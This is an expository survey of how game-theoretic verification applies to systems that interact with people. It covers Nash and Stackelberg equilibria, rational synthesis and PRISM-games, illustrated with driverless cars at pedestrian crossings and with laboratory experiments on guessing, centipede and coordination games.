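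With the payoffs in the crossing example, the core contains exactly the outcomes in which someone gets across safely. These include some delays that Nash equilibrium rules out. If the car waits a second and then goes first, a pedestrian who considers stepping out earlier cannot be sure that the car won't go in the same second. Gutierrez and colleagues recognise that making deviators consider every possible reaction can be too pessimistic, because the other players would never choose some of them. Their alternative counts only reactions that leave the remaining players no worse off than before. The problems they study range in complexity from PSPACE to triply exponential time.

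Their framework assumes that some mechanism, such as a contract between companies, makes agreements binding. A pedestrian at the kerb and a driverless car have no such mechanism.

### Equilibria when chance plays a part

The model checker PRISM-games can compute equilibria even when players move at the same time and may randomise. In a typical query, the user asks for the highest sum of two probabilities achievable in equilibrium, such as two robots' probabilities of reaching their own goals.

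The tool works backwards, one state at a time. For each combination of moves in a state, it adds the immediate reward to the expected value of the next state, separately for each player. This gives a payoff table like the one for the crossing. The tool finds the equilibria of the table, keeps one with the highest total payoff, and uses its values to calculate earlier states. If the game lasts a fixed number of steps, the result is exact. Otherwise the tool repeats the calculation until the values settle, and the result is approximate.

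An equilibrium built this way is subgame-perfect, which means it remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history. It therefore cannot depend on punishments that the punisher would not want to carry out.

Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total gives an optimistic answer, as E-Nash does, but it does not always determine what happens. In the crossing example, the two equilibria without randomness both have a total of 4, so the rule does not determine who goes first.

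These calculations need exact probabilities, which designers seldom have. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) allows an interval for each probability. A robust equilibrium is a choice of strategies that remains an equilibrium for every set of probabilities within the intervals.

A robust equilibrium may not exist, even if there is an equilibrium for each exact set of probabilities. Suppose a pedestrian can take a footbridge, which is worth 0.5, or wait for a gap in the traffic. Waiting is worth 1 if a gap comes and 0 otherwise, and the probability of a gap is between 0.4 and 0.6. At 0.4 the bridge is better, and at 0.6 waiting is better, so no strategy is best in both cases. Even a pedestrian who tosses a coin to decide could do better in either case by always choosing the better option.

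He and Parker handle the intervals by adding an imaginary player, nature, who picks the probabilities. When two players have opposite interests, nature joins the opponent. When each has separate goals, nature tries to minimize their total payoff. An equilibrium of this three-player game may still not be robust, because the probabilities that are worst for the total are not always the ones under which a player gains most by deviating. For each candidate equilibrium, the algorithm therefore computes the most that either player could gain by deviating under any allowed probabilities, and discards the candidate if the gain is above a small tolerance. If no candidate survives, the algorithm stops without an answer.

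The extra check can take much longer. In a 20,450-state model of two robots on a grid, finding an equilibrium took 8.6 seconds with exact probabilities and 48 minutes with intervals of ±0.01. The sum of the robots' probabilities of reaching their goals in time without a crash fell from 0.49 to 0.40, so an error of one percentage point in each step can add up to a large difference. The largest game with separate goals that the tool solved within two hours had about 413,000 states. When players had opposite interests, the tool solved games with more than two million states in less than twice the time it took with exact probabilities.

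The intervals could come from records of operators' errors, as in the interval models of the previous section. They allow for errors in the model's probabilities, but the players' payoffs still have to be exactly right.

### What this asks of a model of people

Rational verification grew out of work on software agents, which pursue goals their owners delegate to them. Someone has to specify these goals, so a verifier may be able to read them. But nobody writes down a pedestrian's goal, so the verifier has to infer it and can get it wrong. Soni and Fox, for example, had assumed a much higher crash penalty than the one that fitted their volunteers. A wrong goal can change which outcomes are equilibria. In the crossing example, the crash became an equilibrium as soon as the goals stopped distinguishing it from waiting.

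The usual justification for predicting an equilibrium also assumes that the game is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the possible moves and everyone's goals, knows that the others know them, and so on. EVE's punishments require each player to see what the others did and to work out how to respond. A pedestrian who has never met a driverless car may not know whether it can detect people, how hard it can brake or what its goal is.

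Even players who know the game fully may not reach an equilibrium, because each must also correctly expect what the others will do. A proof by A-Nash covers a human's strategy only when the other players' strategies are in equilibrium with it. Suppose the car expects the pedestrian to give way and the pedestrian expects the same of the car. Both then go at the same time and collide, although each one's strategy is part of an equilibrium without a crash. A-Nash also treats the car as a player choosing a strategy, but a car whose software is already fixed has in effect moved first, which is a different game.

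## Systems that commit first and people who respond

The designers of a self-driving car choose its strategy before any pedestrian meets it, and pedestrians can then learn how the car behaves and adapt. Game theorists call the player who commits first the leader and the players who respond followers. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the strategy that is best for itself, given that the followers will respond in their own interest.

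With a single follower, the best responses to a leader's strategy s are

**BR(s) = { h : u(s, h) ≥ u(s, h′) for every strategy h′ }**

where u is the follower's payoff. A proof that relies on such responses has BR(s) as its covered behaviour H.

In the one-shot crossing example, if the car always goes, the pedestrian gets 1 by waiting and −100 by going, so waiting is the best response. If the car always waits, the pedestrian gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so going is best. The car gets 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so an owner who cared only about these payoffs would commit the car to going.

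Both cars also pass the check in the version of the game played over time. A pedestrian facing the car that always waits gets 3 by going at any point and 0 by never going, so every best response gets someone across without a crash. The worst-case analysis could not guarantee this. But if the pedestrian makes a mistake, the car that waits only loses some time, while the car that goes hits someone.

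### Ties between best responses

When a follower has several best responses, the definition of a Stackelberg equilibrium must specify which one the follower picks. In a strong Stackelberg equilibrium, the follower picks the one that is best for the leader, and in a weak one, the one that is worst for the leader.

A safety claim can depend on how ties between best responses are broken. Suppose the car always goes and the pedestrian's only goal is to get across first. The pedestrian misses that goal whether they go or wait, so both are best responses. Under the favourable rule the pedestrian waits and the car is safe, while under the unfavourable rule the pedestrian goes and the car crashes. Yes-or-no goals produce many ties like this.

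Ties are rarer with numerical payoffs, but a designer can create one by optimising. Suppose the car goes with probability p, and the pedestrian knows p but not what the car will do this time. With the original payoffs, going is worth 3 − 103p to the pedestrian and waiting is worth p. The two are equal at p = 3/104, or about 2.9 per cent, so the pedestrian is indifferent. A city that wanted cars to wait as often as possible without encouraging people to step out would choose this value. A pedestrian who waits is then safe, but one who steps out is hit about 2.9 per cent of the time.

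Under the unfavourable rule, the city's problem has no optimal solution, because every p above 3/104 works and there is no smallest such p. The city could choose 3 per cent, which gives pedestrians a small but definite reason to wait. This would backfire with the pedestrian who cares only about getting across first, because that pedestrian does better by going if the car ever waits.

### Rational synthesis

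The two tie-breaking rules have counterparts in reactive synthesis. Fisman, Kupferman and Lustig introduced the optimistic version, now called cooperative, in *Rational Synthesis* (2009). The input is a temporal formula for the system's goal and one for each other player's goal. The output is a strategy for the system and a suggested strategy for each other player. If they all follow the suggestions, the system's goal holds and none of them can gain by being the only one to deviate.

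Their example is a pair of computers that share files, as in the previous section, except that each can upload and download in the same step. One computer, the system, commits to uploading in the first step and then copying what the other did in the previous step. The other computer can then keep downloading only if it keeps uploading, so it can achieve its own goal only by helping the system achieve its goal.

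With more players, the suggestions matter. *Synthesis with rational environments* (Kupferman, Perelli and Vardi, 2016) describes a server that decides when each of two agents may download. An agent may download only if the other has just uploaded, and the server wants both to keep uploading. If the server suggests that each agent upload first and then copy the other, neither gains by deviating. But there is also an equilibrium in which neither ever uploads, as in the earlier file-sharing game.

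Kupferman and colleagues therefore define a strong, or non-cooperative, version, in which the system's strategy must work for every equilibrium among the other players. If E(s, h) means that the others' strategies h are in equilibrium given s, the two problems are:

- cooperative: **∃s ∃h [ E(s, h) ∧ φ(s, h) ]**
- non-cooperative: **∃s ∀h [ E(s, h) → φ(s, h) ]**

Both problems are 2EXPTIME-complete for LTL goals, as is ordinary synthesis. *The Complexity of Concurrent Rational Synthesis* (2017) shows that the non-cooperative problem can be solved in polynomial time when the number of players is fixed and their goals are simple, such as reaching or avoiding certain states.

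*Non-cooperative rational synthesis problem for probabilistic strategies* (2024) calls the cooperative version optimistic because a system can rarely suggest strategies to others. Fisman and colleagues have in mind cases where it can. A programmer who implements a published standard usually expects other programs to follow it too. Traffic rules work similarly for people, but a car cannot give each pedestrian a strategy.

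The non-cooperative version is safer, but Kupferman and colleagues conclude that no server strategy solves the file-sharing problem in it. This is correct if the network makes it impossible to download what nobody has uploaded. Their formulas, however, make this rule part of the server's goal, and a server able to break it would have a solution. It could let each agent download for as long as that agent has uploaded at every step, whatever the other agent does. Each agent would then always upload, so the server would never have to break the rule.

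The promise works because φ has to hold only on equilibrium runs. A car that always goes passes for the same reason. It would hit a pedestrian who steps out, violating "never a crash", but a rational pedestrian avoids those runs.

### Checking a controller that already exists

Brice, Raskin and van den Bogaard (2023), in *Rational Verification and Checking for Nash and Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Graph Games*, study how to check a controller that a designer already has, written as a finite machine. They ask whether the leader's payoff exceeds a threshold t in every leader-fixed equilibrium that includes the controller's strategy. A leader-fixed equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no player other than the leader gains by deviating alone. If the controller leaves some choices open, as a protocol often does, the condition must hold for every way of filling them in.

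The method builds the controller into the game:

1. Pair every state of the game with every memory state of the controller.
2. In the leader's states, keep only the moves that the controller allows.
3. If it allows several, let an extra player called Demon choose. Demon gets zero whatever happens and so never gains by deviating, which means that equilibrium does not rule out any of the permitted moves.
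4. Check whether the leader gets more than t in every equilibrium of this product game.

Suppose the car waits three seconds and then goes. The product contains four copies of the undecided state, one for each memory state, and only the pedestrian still has a choice. Going is worth 3 to the pedestrian in the first three copies. In the fourth, waiting is worth 1 and going is worth −100. The pedestrian therefore crosses within three seconds in every equilibrium, and the car gets 1. So the car passes with t = 0 and fails with t = 2.

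The product is only polynomially larger than the game and the controller, so the difficulty lies in the last step. It depends on the players' payoffs and on whether their responses must be Nash equilibria or subgame-perfect:

| Players' payoffs | Nash responses | Subgame-perfect responses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no goals (parity) | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Speed of reaching a target | coNP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
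| Long-run average | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Discounted sum | Not known to be decidable | Not known to be decidable |
| Energy | Undecidable | Undecidable |

For the coNP-complete problems, a bad equilibrium always has a short description that a computer can check quickly, although finding it may take exponential time. A limitation of the result for long-run averages is that a controller also passes if the other players have no rational response at all.

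In an energy game, each player must keep a running total, such as a battery level, from falling below zero. Brice and colleagues prove undecidability by using the players' energy levels as the counters of a simple computer. If a run simulates a counter incorrectly, some player gains by deviating, so the equilibria correspond to correct simulations, and checking them all would solve the halting problem. With Nash responses, a search will eventually find a bad equilibrium if one exists, but it can never confirm that there is none. Real batteries have a maximum charge, so a designer can avoid undecidability by making the charge part of the state, though this makes the game much larger.

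In a discounted-sum game, later rewards count for less. Verification is then at least as hard as deciding, given numbers a, b, t and a discount factor λ, whether each uₙ can be chosen to be a or b so that the infinite sum Σ uₙλⁿ is exactly t. Brice's thesis still lists this problem as open.

### People with several goals

To assign payoffs, the designer must know how people weigh one goal against another. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (Bruyère, Raskin and Tamines, 2022) avoids this requirement by treating the system's environment as one follower with a list of yes-or-no goals. Once the system's strategy is fixed, a run is Pareto-optimal if no other possible run achieves all the same goals and at least one more. The system must meet its specification on every Pareto-optimal run.

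In their example, a driverless car crosses a junction when its light turns green. The follower controls the lights and two other cars, and has four goals: (1) no car waits forever, (2) the second car crosses before the third, (3) the third crosses before the second, and (4) several cars cross at once. The lights could cause a crash by turning green for cars on intersecting paths, but no run with a crash is Pareto-optimal. The Pareto-optimal runs achieve either goals 1, 3 and 4 or goals 1 and 2. The driverless car crosses safely in both cases, so it passes verification.

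The verifier can check the system without listing all the Pareto-optimal runs. It looks for a run on which the system fails, then for one that is better for the follower and on which the system succeeds. If there is one, the verifier discards every run that is worse for the follower than this one and continues. If not, the system fails the check. For LTL goals the problem is PSPACE-complete, no harder than ordinary model checking, whereas checking all Nash equilibria takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. If the controller leaves choices open, however, the problem becomes 2EXPTIME-complete.

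In the crossing example, this method distinguishes the two cars, which best responses could not do. Suppose the pedestrian's first goal is never to be hit and the second is to start crossing at once. Against a car that always goes, stepping out achieves only the second goal and waiting achieves only the first. Neither is better on both counts, so the crash is Pareto-optimal and the car fails. Against a car that always waits, stepping out at once achieves both goals, so the car passes. Because the method assigns no weights to the goals, H still includes a pedestrian in a reckless hurry, unless the designer forgets to list the second goal.

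### Cars that always yield

A car that always waits is safe, but *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses the game of Chicken to argue that people will take advantage of it. According to Planetizen's summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, pedestrians today usually let cars go first, even when the pedestrians have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or not looking. They have no such fear of a car that reliably stops when it has room to brake. UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, reported predictions that cities might become more pedestrian-oriented and that slow journeys might put people off driverless cars.

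The calculation with p shows that even slight unreliability deters people. With the original payoffs, a pedestrian waits if the chance that the car fails to stop is above 2.9 per cent. If the pedestrian's loss from a crash is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.03 per cent. Human drivers therefore need to be dangerous only occasionally to keep pedestrians on the kerb. A designer could copy this by programming a car to ignore some pedestrians at random, but regulators should not allow it.

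The car's owner would gain most if everyone believed that it never stops, but the car cannot credibly commit to this because everyone knows that it has brakes and that its makers want it to use them. A pedestrian, however, can commit by stepping out while looking at a phone. The pedestrian is then the leader, and the car's best response is to stop.

The evidence since 2018 is mostly indirect. Volunteers who deliberately tested Soni and Fox's safety operator provide some support, but they knew they were in an experiment with a very slow vehicle. On real streets, Waymo's taxis have covered too many miles for pedestrians to have brought them to a standstill, but crash statistics don't include how long the cars wait. A proper test would compare how often people step out in front of driverless and human-driven cars at the same crossings.

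A car can also follow a policy between always yielding and never yielding. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) used a virtual-reality driving simulator to compare both extremes with cars whose behaviour depends on what the human driver does. Such a policy is still a commitment, like the file-sharing computer's policy of copying its partner. But the participants were drivers at junctions, who have less to fear from a collision than pedestrians do.

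### Planning around a driver's response

Some planners use people's responses deliberately. In Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, the car chooses its next few actions a by solving

**maximise R(x, a, b\*(x, a)), where b\*(x, a) is the b that maximises Q(x, a, b).**

Here x is the current situation, b is the human driver's actions, R is the car's reward, and Q is the driver's reward. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* describes the approach as a leader–follower game.

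Sadigh and colleagues' planner merges in front of a driver because it predicts that they will brake, whereas a planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle merges behind them. Their planner also influenced drivers in ways nobody had programmed, such as blocking two lanes to move someone into a third, or backing up slightly at a junction so that the other car would go first. In their user study, the car appeared to influence people as intended. In *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) found this kind of planning more efficient than treating people as obstacles, and extended it to cars that probe how a particular driver behaves.

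Efficiency and influence are different from safety. The planner learns Q from recorded driving by assuming that people are approximately rational and choose each action with probability proportional to exp(Q). If braking and not braking are the only options, and Q is 3 higher for braking, the driver fails to brake about 5 per cent of the time. A planner that assumes the driver always chooses the best response ignores that 5 per cent. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) also criticises research on interaction-aware controllers for relying mainly on simulations without human drivers.

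### When people do not see or believe the commitment

In Sadigh and colleagues' formula, the driver responds as if they already knew the car's planned actions. Every leader–follower guarantee makes a similar assumption. If people instead believe the system follows another strategy ŝ, the proof has to cover their best responses to that strategy, BR(ŝ), and it may fail even though everyone responds perfectly to what they believe. A car that always goes will hit a pedestrian who thinks it always stops. If the car always stops but the pedestrian thinks it always goes, both wait, and the only result is a delay.

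A driverless car can also be harder to exploit when pedestrians cannot tell it from a human-driven one. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports Millard-Ball's caveat that pedestrians must be able to tell which cars are driverless. If they cannot, and human drivers fail to stop one time in ten, stepping out is worthwhile under the original payoffs only when driverless cars make up more than 71 per cent of traffic. With a crash penalty of 10,000, the threshold is 99.7 per cent. Labelling driverless cars would make their commitment visible, which would help pedestrians respond correctly but also make the cars easier to exploit.

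People need time to learn from experience. By the 3/n rule for rare errors, a pedestrian would have to see about 100 cars stop without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 2.9 per cent. A software update can change the cars' strategy overnight, and pedestrians will keep responding to the old one until they notice. If the cars yield less often after the update, pedestrians who had correctly learned to trust the previous version are in the most danger.

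## Safe in all equilibria or safe in one

When pedestrians respond to an outdated idea of how the car behaves, they and the car are not in equilibrium, so a proof about equilibrium play doesn't cover them. Even for players in equilibrium, "safe in equilibrium" can mean that at least one equilibrium is safe (the existential reading, which E-Nash checks) or that all of them are (the universal reading, which A-Nash checks).

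### When one safe equilibrium is enough

An existential proof shows that a safe convention is possible. Once everyone expects it, nobody gains by breaking it alone. Such a proof can be enough if someone can recommend the convention and people follow it. Fisman and colleagues assume this when they let the designer suggest a strategy to each player.

At a crossing, a traffic light can make the recommendation. Suppose it gives priority to the car and the pedestrian equally often. Each side knows from the light what the other will do, and its best response is still to wait when the other goes and to go when the other waits. Both sides therefore do best to obey, so they never crash and each gets an average payoff of 2.

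Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium. A random signal recommends an action to each player, and no player gains by disobeying while the others obey. Let p(a, b) be the probability that the signal recommends a to the pedestrian and b to the car, and let u be the pedestrian's payoff. The pedestrian's condition is

**Σ_b p(a, b) · [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)] ≥ 0 for all actions a and a′**

and the car has a matching one. These conditions are linear in p, so a linear program can find the correlated equilibrium with the highest total payoff. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Correlated Equilibria and Fairness in Concurrent Stochastic Games*, added this method to PRISM-games. On one set of random games with three players and four actions each, it took 0.08 seconds, while finding the best Nash equilibrium took almost ten minutes.

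People may disobey even when obeying is in everyone's interest. If pedestrians ignore one red light in a hundred, one encounter in 200 ends in a crash, because the light is red for them half the time. A pedestrian with a green light also has to trust the car to obey its own red light, and the same 2.9 per cent threshold applies. An existential proof can therefore support a safety case only alongside data on how often people follow the recommendation.

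### Players who follow different equilibria

The universal reading looks more like a guarantee because any equilibrium will do, as long as all the players pick the same one. As we saw, a car and a pedestrian who each expect the other to give way will collide, even though each is playing a part in a safe equilibrium.

This could easily happen with visitors. Suppose that cars in a city always go first, and that one pedestrian in a hundred comes from a place where cars always give way. One encounter in a hundred then ends in a crash, because the driver and the pedestrian are playing their parts in different equilibria, although each equilibrium is safe.

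Brenguier and colleagues call a set of solutions rectangular if combining players' strategies from different solutions always gives another solution. They prove that the solution sets of synthesis rules based on Nash or subgame-perfect equilibrium are not rectangular in general. A verifier could require safety for every combination of equilibrium strategies. At the crossing, however, going and waiting are each part of some equilibrium for both sides, so this check would cover every combination of moves, just as worst-case verification does.

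Bloem and colleagues suggest a smaller extension, in which the system must also work when others change their behaviour without lowering their own payoffs. This covers a program that achieves its goal in an unexpected way, but not the visitor at the crossing, whose mistake lowers their payoff from 1 to −100.

### Randomised play

We saw earlier that a pedestrian is indifferent between going and waiting if the car goes with probability 3/104. The payoffs are symmetric, so the car is also indifferent if the pedestrian goes with that probability. If both go with this probability, neither can gain by changing, so this is the third equilibrium of the one-shot game. They crash with probability (3/104)², or about once in 1,200 encounters.

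The risk is higher in the game over time, because two players who both wait must choose again. Suppose each goes with probability p every second. A player who never goes gets 1, because the other eventually crosses. A player who goes in a given second gets 3 − 103p on average. These are equal when p = 2/103, and the probability that the encounter ends in a crash is then

**p² / (1 − (1 − p)²) = p / (2 − p) = 1/102.**

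The same game passed A-Nash for "never a crash" earlier, but only because Gutierrez and colleagues leave out strategies that randomise.

Such an equilibrium can matter even if nobody randomizes. In the one-shot game, a car faces the same odds if 3 pedestrians in 104 always go and the rest always wait. The exact numbers are questionable, though, because each player's probability has to keep the other player indifferent and so depends on the other player's payoffs. If the pedestrian's loss from a crash rises from 100 to 10,000, then in the one-shot equilibrium the car goes much less often and the pedestrian steps out exactly as often as before. I would expect the pedestrian to be the one who becomes more careful.

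Adding randomised strategies to the check is difficult. Brice notes that in stochastic games where players randomise and maximise their expected payoffs, it is undecidable whether an equilibrium exists with payoffs in a given range, even if players receive payoffs only at the end. The problem becomes NP-complete if all players are extremely risk-averse, but that is a strong assumption to make about pedestrians, who sometimes step out in front of cars.

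### When no equilibrium exists

As we saw with A-Nash, a universal claim is trivially true if the game has no equilibrium. Suppose a delivery robot blocks a pavement, and two residents, Ann and Ben, take turns deciding whether to report it. The first report ends the game, because the city then removes the robot.

| | Ann's payoff | Ben's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever reports | 2 | 0 |
| Ann reports | 1 | 2 |
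| Ben reports | 0 | 1 |

This game has no subgame-perfect equilibrium in which neither player randomises. In such an equilibrium, Ben would always have to plan to report at some later turn. Otherwise Ann would never report, and Ben would do better to report himself. But Ann would rather report than let Ben do it, so she reports just before any turn at which he plans to. When Ben reaches a turn at which he plans to report, he therefore does better to skip it and wait for her, which contradicts his plan.

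The specification "the robot never blocks the pavement" holds in every subgame-perfect equilibrium because there are none, even though the robot blocks the pavement from the start. Brice calls this the temptation of chaos, since a system can pass the check by leaving people with no rational response. In Brice's own example, the system controls nothing and always gets a payoff of 0, but the specification that it gets more than 1 still passes.

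The simplest fix is to check that an equilibrium exists, which Brenguier and colleagues require in their definition of universal rational synthesis. Brice and colleagues propose a more informative fix, achaotic rational verification, which tests the responses that are as close to rational as possible. Closeness is measured by ε-subgame-perfect equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by deviating, whatever has happened so far. The verifier finds the smallest ε for which such an equilibrium exists, then checks the specification against every equilibrium for that ε.

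For Ann and Ben the smallest ε is 1, and the robot now fails. But neither of them can ever gain more than 1 by changing strategy, so every pair of strategies qualifies, and the repaired check in this game is just a worst-case check of everything the residents might do.

In games with long-run average payoffs, a smallest ε always exists, and binary search can find it. Each step of the search solves a problem in NP, and the whole problem is P^NP-complete. Brice shows that the repair is unnecessary for Nash responses in these games, and for both kinds of response in parity, energy and discounted-sum games, because these responses always exist.

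### Options that exist only in the model

Suppose a pedestrian has three options. Pressing a button and crossing after the traffic stops is safe and worth 2. Crossing immediately is unsafe and worth 1, and staying put is worth 0. Pressing the button is the only best response, so the model passes the universal check. If the real button is broken, crossing immediately becomes the best response, and the real crossing is unsafe in its only equilibrium.

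The model includes everything the real pedestrian can do, plus one option the real pedestrian doesn't have. An extra option like this never invalidates a worst-case proof. In this example, the worst-case check would have failed from the start, because the model already let the pedestrian cross at once. The conservative overapproximation that Dalrymple and colleagues ask for can therefore make an equilibrium claim unsound.

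With a single pedestrian, the claim does carry over if at least one best response in the model is also available in reality. The highest achievable payoff is then the same in both, so every real best response is also a best response in the model. The designer would only have to make sure that the button works. With several people, this condition is not enough, because an option that exists only in the model can eliminate a dangerous equilibrium from the model and leave a safe one.

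Verifiers also alter models on purpose, routinely shrinking them by merging parts of a graph that behave identically. Merging preserves the truth of every temporal formula, but *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (Gutierrez, Harrenstein and colleagues, 2018) shows that it can destroy equilibria. In the paper's example, one player wants p to hold at some point, another wants q to, and the third wants neither ever to hold. The original game has a Nash equilibrium and the merged one has none, so the merged game would pass a universal check of any property.

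This happens because strategies in this example depend on the states visited so far. When two states have identical futures, a player may still be able to tell from the state which moves led to it, and loses this information when a tool merges the two. The problem can arise in games with more than two players, and it also affects subgame-perfect equilibria. The paper gives three other definitions of a strategy under which merging is harmless.

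Admissibility, the more cautious assumption about rationality, has a similar weakness. Brenguier and colleagues point out that simplifying a game can both add admissible strategies and remove them. Their method therefore computes upper and lower bounds, so that a strategy that wins in the simplified game also wins in the full one.

### Rules for choosing among equilibria

If a game has a dangerous equilibrium, a designer may argue that nobody would play it. Game theorists have proposed several rules for excluding some equilibria. It is easier to prove that all the remaining equilibria are safe, but the proof covers less behaviour. Each rule is a prediction about how people will play, and it supports a safety claim only to the extent that the prediction is correct.

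Subgame perfection removes equilibria that depend on threats nobody would carry out. Suppose the pedestrian chooses first, and a human driver sees the choice before responding. In one Nash equilibrium, the driver plans to go whatever happens, so the pedestrian waits. But if the pedestrian stepped out anyway, the driver would get 1 by stopping and −100 by going, so the threat is not credible. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, the pedestrian steps out and the driver stops.

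This is a sensible prediction if both know the game, but it doesn't make the crossing safer. The rule discards the equilibrium in which the pedestrian stays on the kerb and keeps the one that relies on the driver's brakes. It also keeps the randomised equilibrium of the game played over time, because the players face the same choice again after each second that both wait.

Software can make an irrational threat credible because the system will act as programmed, as with a car programmed never to stop. Brice and colleagues therefore require subgame perfection only of the other players, and only after histories possible under the system's strategy.

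Another rule is to pick the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, as PRISM-games does. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with three cars at a junction, where car 2's path crosses the paths of cars 1 and 3. A car gets 5 for going safely and −5 for yielding while another car goes. If all three yield, each gets −10. In a crash, a car gets −100 if it had the right of way and −1,000 if it should have yielded. The rule selects the equilibrium in which cars 1 and 3 go and car 2 yields.

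The selected equilibrium can depend on a single number. If car 2 has a reckless driver who values a three-way crash at −4.5 instead of −1,000, that driver would rather crash than yield to the other two. The selected equilibrium is then one in which car 2 goes and the others yield. A designer who used −1,000 would send cars 1 and 3 into the path of a driver who won't stop. Observing ordinary traffic might not reveal the error, because the three-way crash occurs in neither of the selected equilibria.

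PRISM-games can also select the fairest equilibrium, the one with the smallest differences between the players' payoffs. In the fairest Nash equilibrium at the junction, car 1 always yields, car 2 goes with probability 0.136 and car 3 goes with probability 0.015. Cars 2 and 3 then collide about once in 494 encounters, and every car gets less than −9 on average. With a shared signal, the fairest solution is to let a fair coin decide whether car 2 goes or the other two do, so the cars never crash and each gets 0 on average.

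For safety, the worst equilibrium matters more than the best or the fairest. Gutierrez and colleagues show how to approximate both the lowest total payoff and the lowest payoff to the worst-off player across all equilibria that satisfy a given property. These values give a designer an idea of how bad the outcome could be, but only when players use strategies without randomness.

Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten introduced, accounts for how much players lose if they are wrong about each other. In a two-player game with two equilibria in which neither player randomizes, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the players' losses from deviating alone.

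Suppose a worker and a robot can lift a beam together, for a payoff of 3 each. Lifting alone gives the lifter −5, and holding back gives 0. The product of the two players' losses from deviating alone is 3 × 3 = 9 when both lift and 5 × 5 = 25 when both hold back, so holding back is risk-dominant even though lifting together has the higher total payoff. The worker should lift only if the robot will lift with probability above 5/8. When the robot is unfamiliar, risk dominance seems to predict the worker's behavior better, and a robot that assumed the equilibrium with the highest total would sometimes lift alone.

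At the crossing, risk dominance is less helpful. In the equilibrium where the car goes first, the car would lose 3 by deviating and the pedestrian would lose 101, so the product is 303. In the other equilibrium the losses are reversed and the product is the same, so the rule selects neither. Harsanyi and Selten's full theory requires identical players to behave identically, so in the one-shot game it selects the randomised equilibrium, in which they sometimes crash. If a crash instead costs the pedestrian 10,000, the products are 30,003 and 303, and risk dominance predicts that the pedestrian gives way. That is plausible for most adults, but a car that relied on it would hit anyone who didn't give way.

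## How people play games in the laboratory

Economists test predictions such as risk dominance by paying volunteers according to the outcome of a game. This lets the experimenter set the payoffs instead of guessing them. People often depart from equilibrium, which can make a system safer or more dangerous, depending on the game.

### Guessing games

In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) asked groups of 15 to 18 people to each choose a number from 0 to 100. Whoever came closest to p times the group's average, where p was 1/2, 2/3 or 4/3, won 20 Deutschmarks (about $13). The others received only a small attendance fee. The 166 participants played four rounds and saw everyone's choices after each one.

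When p is below 1, the only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to choose 0. The average cannot exceed 100, so with p = 2/3 it makes no sense to choose a number above 67. If everybody sees this, it makes no sense to choose one above 44, and so on down to 0. In the first round of these sessions, nobody chose 0, and only 6 per cent chose a number below 10. The median choice was 17 for p = 1/2 and about 33 for p = 2/3. Many people chose a number near 50p, which is the best choice if the others average 50, or near 50p², which is the best choice if the others average 50p. Anyone who had played the equilibrium would have lost, because the best choice was about 13.5 for p = 1/2 and about 25 for p = 2/3.

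Choices then fell from round to round. By the fourth round, more than half of the choices with p = 1/2 were below 1, though only 3 of the 48 participants chose 0. With p = 2/3, the median in each group was still between 3 and 10. Nagel found no sign that people reasoned more deeply with practice. They mostly adjusted according to whether their last choice had been too high or too low.

An equilibrium proof therefore applies better to practised players than to beginners, provided that they get the same kind of feedback as players in the laboratory. Nagel's participants saw every chosen number on a blackboard, but a pedestrian who crosses safely doesn't learn whether the driver had planned to stop.

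### The centipede game

In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) had two players alternate between moves. On each move, a player could take the larger of two piles of money, which ended the game, or pass. In the four-move version, the piles started at 40 and 10 cents and doubled with every pass. On the last move, the second player could take $3.20 or pass and receive $1.60. A selfish player would take, so the first player should take one move earlier, and the same reasoning applies back to the first move. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the first player therefore takes the 40 cents at once.

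Only 37 of McKelvey and Palfrey's 662 games ended on the first move, and in 23 others neither player ever took the larger pile. When they quadrupled the stakes in the four-move game, the share that ended on the first move rose from 7 to 15 per cent.

EconPort, a teaching site for experimental economics, suggests that if some players are altruists, selfish players have a reason to imitate them by passing, and that people may also simply make errors. Altruism can't be the only explanation, because *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games* (1996) found that people often missed the equilibrium even when passing left the total payoff unchanged. Practice helps to some extent. In *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015), which had ten rounds per treatment, play moved towards the equilibrium somewhat faster.

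Passing usually left the players richer than equilibrium play would have. It also makes a system safer if passing means not grabbing a shared resource. But if passing means delaying a plant's shutdown while profits and risks both grow, people will run the plant for longer than the equilibrium predicts.

### Coordination that gets worse with practice

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, studied groups of 14 to 16 students who each chose an effort level from 1 to 7. A student's payoff in dollars was

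**0.60 + 0.20 · (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 · (own effort).**

Everyone earns $1.30 if all choose 7, and $0.70 if all choose 1. It is an equilibrium for everyone to choose the same level, whichever level that is, because a student who moves up or down alone loses 10 cents per step. MobLab, which makes classroom experiments, describes level 7 as the best equilibrium for everyone but also the riskiest.

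In the first round, 31 per cent of the 107 students chose an effort of 7 and hardly anyone chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent chose 1, and the lowest effort was 1 in all seven groups. With practice, the students had come close to the worst equilibrium. A verifier that selected the equilibrium with the highest total payoff, as PRISM-games can, would have predicted that everyone would choose 7.

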